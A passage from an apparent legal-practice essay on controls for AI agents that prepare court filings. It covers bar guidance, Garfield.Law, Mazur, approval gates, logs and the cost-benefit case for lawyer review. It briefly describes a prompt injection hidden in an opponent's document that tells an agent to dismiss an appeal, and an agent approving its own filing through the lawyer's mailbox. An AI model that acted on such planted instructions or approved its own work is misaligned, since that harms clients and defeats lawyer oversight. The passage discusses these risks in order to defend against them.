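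California has said that an agent may not file without approval. But no American bar appears to have decided whether a lawyer may give an agent an e-filing password to submit a document the lawyer has already approved. Florida's 2012 opinion allows this for a trusted paralegal, but the court's own terms may forbid it for software.

### Garfield.Law and the *Mazur* case

To authorise Garfield.Law, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had to decide what an AI-based firm must do before it opens. The SRA announced the authorisation in May 2025. Garfield.Law uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process, and its software can take a case from a polite reminder to the documents for a trial.

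The SRA wanted to know how Garfield would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with AI hallucinations. The SRA said the software cannot propose case law and takes a step only if the client has approved it. It also said that named solicitors are accountable for everything the software produces, and that the firm must carry the same insurance as any other. Philip Young, a solicitor and co-founder, said he would check every output at first and move to checking samples later.

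Garfield's arrangement differs from California's rule in who approves each step. A business owner knows whether the customer paid the invoice, so her approval is a useful check on the facts. She is much less likely to notice that the claim names the wrong legal entity or overstates the interest owed. The ban on proposing case law partly compensates by preventing the agent from citing invented cases. This works for small debt claims, which seldom depend on precedent, but it would severely limit an agent that drafts appeals.

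The *Mazur* litigation then raised doubts about who may conduct a case. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence to conduct litigation, which includes starting a claim, without authorisation. A law firm had sued two people over unpaid legal fees, and an employee who was not a solicitor had signed the claim. In September 2025 the High Court held that such an employee may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed firms whose paralegals and legal executives ran many cases.

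The Court of Appeal took a more permissive view in March 2026. It held that an unauthorised employee may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer, as long as that lawyer remains responsible and supervises properly. How closely the lawyer must supervise depends on the task.

The case was about people, and the offence applies to a "person", so the case does not directly settle what software may do. For an AI agent, the useful question is whether the solicitor behind it is still conducting the litigation. A solicitor who reads and approves each claim form has a strong argument that she is, but the argument is much weaker if her agent issues hundreds of claims that nobody at the firm has seen. Garfield's named solicitors would therefore need to actually supervise its work as well as accept the blame for it.

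The table compares these documents with Oregon's opinion on chatbots, which covers agents that send messages.

| Document | What it asks for | Does it bind lawyers? |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar of California, Practical Guidance | Lawyer approval of every court document, limited access, monitoring | No, though it interprets rules that do |
| California Legislature, SB 574 | No delegating the practice of law to generative AI, personal verification of citations | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
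| State Bar of California, proposed comments | Professional judgment about all aspects of AI use | No, still open for comment |
| New York State Bar Association, Guideline 9E | Supervision of systems authorized to act | No |
| Florida Bar, proposed opinion | No negotiating, depositions or other work that needs a lawyer's judgment | No, and not yet approved |
| Oregon State Bar, Formal Opinion 2026-208 | Lawyer approval before a chatbot sends unprompted emails or letters | No |
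| SRA, authorisation of Garfield.Law | Client approval of each step, no proposing case law, accountable solicitors | It concerns one firm |

A firm that works in several states could follow California's guidance everywhere. It is stricter about filing than the other American guidance, and a lawyer who approves every court paper will rarely break a looser rule.

### One filing from draft to docket

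California requires approval, limited access and monitoring but leaves the design to the firm. The notice of appeal from the earlier example shows where each control belongs. The court entered judgment on November 2, 2026, and the notice is due on December 2. The notice is barely a page long and must name the appealing party, the judgment and the court that will hear the appeal.

The firm should begin with credentials, because an agent cannot misuse a password it does not have. The agent gets its own account on the firm's system, which opens only this client's folder. It also gets a court-records login that lets it view the docket but not file documents, and the lawyer keeps the e-filing password.

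Separate credentials also protect against prompt injection attacks. A client's folder contains many documents the opponent wrote, and one of them could include hidden instructions for an AI system to dismiss the appeal. A well-designed agent should ignore those instructions, but nobody can be sure it always will. If the agent has no way to file, it cannot carry them out.

Darapaneni and colleagues separate control over the data an agent can reach from control over what it can do, which they call "action control". Many firms will think of data access and forget action control. An agent may need to read a lawyer's entire correspondence with an opponent but have no reason to send anything. Email systems can often enforce that limit. Microsoft's permissions for mailbox software, for example, separate reading and drafting messages from sending them.

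The same limits must apply to any agents that the first one starts, as in the Florida Bar's calendar example. No agent should be able to give another a permission it does not have itself.

Next, the agent prepares the filing without submitting it. It puts everything the court's system will ask for into one package:

- the finished PDF and any attachments;
- the court and the case number;
- the type of document, chosen from the court's menu;
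- the party for whom the lawyer is filing;
- the date and time of submission.

Once the package is complete, the system locks it. If the agent later finds a spelling mistake, it has to make a new package and ask for approval again. This is a nuisance, but without the lock, the agent could file a different version from the one the lawyer approved.

The approval gate should record exactly what the lawyer approved. Software can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even a comma in the notice changes the string. When the lawyer approves the package, the system stores the package's hash, then calculates it again just before submission. If the two hashes differ, the system stops the filing.

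The hash needs to cover the whole package, not only the PDF. Otherwise the system could let a sound document be filed in the wrong case, as in *Williams v Williams*. If the package includes the case number, the lawyer at least approves the destination too. The approval screen should show the docket itself, not the agent's summary of it, beside the package.

The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. If lawyers approve filings by email, an agent with access to the lawyer's mailbox could open the request, click the link and approve its own work. The lawyer should approve on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, ideally with a code from a phone.

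After that, the lawyer can log in and upload the package personally, which takes a few minutes and avoids any dispute about sharing passwords. A firm with many filings may prefer a small conventional program that holds the login and only submits packages with a matching approval. The program follows fixed rules, so text in a document can't change what it does. But it still uses the lawyer's account, so the firm must check that the court allows this.

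### The log and the deadline

The log should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the filing. At a minimum, it should record the instruction the agent received and who gave it, the documents the agent used, the package and its hash, who approved it and when, and the court's confirmation. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend logging every handoff between agents and the source of each instruction. Recording the source would show whether an agent withdrew a motion because the lawyer told it to or because it followed a sentence in the opponent's letter.

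The agent must not be able to edit the log. A firm should also keep its own copy of the submitted file, because federal courts stamp a header on documents downloaded from the docket. The stamped copy will have a different hash, and someone comparing it with the approval record might wrongly conclude that the agent changed the document.

To catch a filing that bypassed the approval gate, the firm needs a record from outside its own system, because its own log shows only approved filings. The federal courts' e-filing system keeps a transaction log of everything submitted through an account, which the account holder can look up. A paralegal who compares that log with the firm's approvals each evening will find any filing that nobody authorized. The next morning, the firm can still tell the judge and, in most cases, withdraw the paper.

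The approval gate can itself cause a missed deadline, because a filing that nobody approves does not go out. If the request reaches the lawyer at 10 p.m. on December 2 and she is asleep, a good notice will go unfiled and the appeal will be lost. Thanksgiving, on November 26, makes it more likely that someone will be away.

A workable schedule would have the agent finish the package by Monday, November 23. If the lawyer has not responded by November 30, the request goes to a second, named lawyer, and someone also telephones. On December 1 a person files the notice by hand, whether or not the agent's system is working. The firm should not count on the court to excuse a breakdown. Federal deadlines move if the clerk's office is inaccessible, but a fault in the firm's own software ordinarily does not count as inaccessibility.

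Letting the agent file by itself if nobody has answered an hour before midnight would break California's guidance, even though, judged by the odds alone, a notice with a small chance of containing a mistake is better than no notice. The paper might also be unsigned, although *Becker v. Montgomery* suggests that a court would let the lawyer sign a notice of appeal later.

A better way to get nearly the same protection is to approve the filing early and schedule its submission. On November 23, the lawyer reads the notice, discusses it with the client and approves that exact package for submission at noon on December 1 unless she cancels it. Her review and approval satisfy California's guidance, and nobody has to be awake on the last night. If the court's confirmation has not arrived by 1 p.m., a paralegal still has a day and a half to find out why.

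Before relying on these safeguards, a firm should try to make them fail. Someone can change one word in a document after approval and see whether the system refuses to file it, or prepare a package with another client's case number and see whether the reviewer notices. These tests take an afternoon, and the firm has to run them itself because outside studies can't show whether its own approval gate works.

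A lawyer in solo practice needs a much simpler system. If the agent drafts the notice and the lawyer uploads it, withholding the password from the agent provides most of the protection that the gate would. But she has no easy substitute for the second lawyer, so she should arrange for a colleague to file for her if she falls ill, as careful solo lawyers did before AI.

### When approval is worth its cost

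A firm could require approval for everything an agent does or only for steps that are hard to reverse. The choice depends on what a review prevents and what it costs. Approval is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c + q × M

The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent, which is the probability of an error (p) times the share of errors the reviewer catches (d) times the loss from an uncaught error (L). The right side is the cost of the review (c) plus the probability that waiting for approval makes the firm miss the deadline (q) times the loss from missing it (M).

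Suppose the appeal is worth $200,000 to the client. Either a serious error in the notice or a missed deadline could lose the appeal, so L and M are both $200,000. Assume that 1% of the agent's notices contain such an error, that the lawyer catches 60% of them, that her review costs $150, and that one approval in a thousand comes too late. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for legal agents. The review prevents an expected loss of $1,200 and costs $350, including $200 for the risk of delay.

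A mistake in a routine notice, such as a lawyer's change of address, might cost $500 to fix. The same review would prevent an expected loss of only $3. At $300 an hour, $3 pays for 36 seconds of the lawyer's time.

| Filing | Loss from an error | Expected loss prevented | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of appeal | $200,000 | $1,200 | $350 |
| Answer to a small lawsuit | $30,000 | $180 | $180 |
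| Routine notice | $500 | $3 | $150 |

The middle row is the break-even point if a missed deadline is as bad as an error. The last row applies if nobody minds the notice being a day late.

For the appeal, the result depends less on the reviewer's skill than on avoiding delay. Requiring approval would still be worthwhile if the lawyer caught only 18% of the errors, but if more than about one approval in 190 came too late, the firm would do better without the requirement. Finding a second lawyer to approve filings may therefore help more than making the first one read more carefully.

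The case for approval weakens as the agent improves. If the other values stay the same, reviewing the notice of appeal is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.3%. Review may stop being worthwhile at a higher error rate than that, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But a firm would need to check more than a thousand notices and find no errors to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.3%, and few firms file that many appeals.

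The formula treats each filing separately, which understates the value of checking work the agent repeats. Suppose the agent uses one template for fifty routine notices, and the template has a 1% chance of being wrong. Fifty mistakes at $500 each would cost $25,000, so reviewing the template prevents an expected loss of $150 and just covers its cost. It makes sense to review the template and then look only briefly at the individual notices.

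Who pays for the review also affects how much of it a firm will do. The State Bar of California allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing AI output. A bankruptcy firm that charges a flat fee absorbs that cost and also files the most papers, so it has the strongest reason to skimp on review.

To base approval on reversibility, people at the firm should list in advance how much review each type of filing needs. Courts' filing menus already sort papers by type, so the firm can mark each type as needing full review, a quick look or none. Anything missing from the list should get full review. An agent should never decide for itself that a step is minor, because if it has misunderstood the case, it will probably misjudge the risk too.

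Even a good list will sometimes be wrong. A notice of dismissal and a notice of a new address may appear close together on the same menu. A first dismissal of a claim can often be corrected, while a second can end the claim for good, but both use the same menu entry. The list would therefore have to treat every dismissal as final.

### Why a regulator may still want a flat ban

By this calculation, California's rule is too strict, because it requires a lawyer to approve a change of address as well as an appeal. A regulator can still have good reasons to accept the extra work.

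The firm chooses the numbers, but the client bears most of the loss. A firm that pays $150 for each review and expects its client or its insurer to pay for a lost appeal will be inclined to believe that its agent rarely makes mistakes. Mistaken filings also waste opponents' and judges' time, which a regulator can take into account even if the firm does not.

A flat rule is also easier to enforce. To apply the formula after something has gone wrong, a disciplinary body would have to hear experts from both sides and decide what error rate the firm should have expected a year earlier. Under California's guidance, it only has to ask whether a lawyer approved the document. The firm can answer quickly if it has kept a proper log, but will have trouble if it hasn't.

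The ban is also consistent with existing law on signatures. A lawyer who signs a motion must make a reasonable inquiry into it even if a mistake would probably cause little loss, so an exception to the ban for such cases would not remove that duty.

The best objection to requiring a lawyer's approval for every paper is that a lawyer who must approve hundreds of trivial ones will get used to approving without reading, and may miss one that matters. Firms can reduce this risk by sending important filings to a separate queue with a different screen, so that approving an appeal does not feel like approving a change of address. A regulator could also exempt a short list of harmless notices from approval once there is evidence on how agents handle them.

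A ban on filing court documents without a lawyer's review has a modest cost. Suppose a firm files 1,000 routine notices a year, and a lawyer spends two minutes reviewing each one, at a cost of $10. The firm pays $10,000 a year to prevent an expected $3,000 in losses, a net cost of $7,000. The rule pays for itself if the reviews also stop one $200,000 mistake every 28 years, such as a second dismissal filed as a routine notice. The same rule would be much harder to justify for the thousands of reminders and acknowledgements that an agent sends, because a person could correct most of them with another email.
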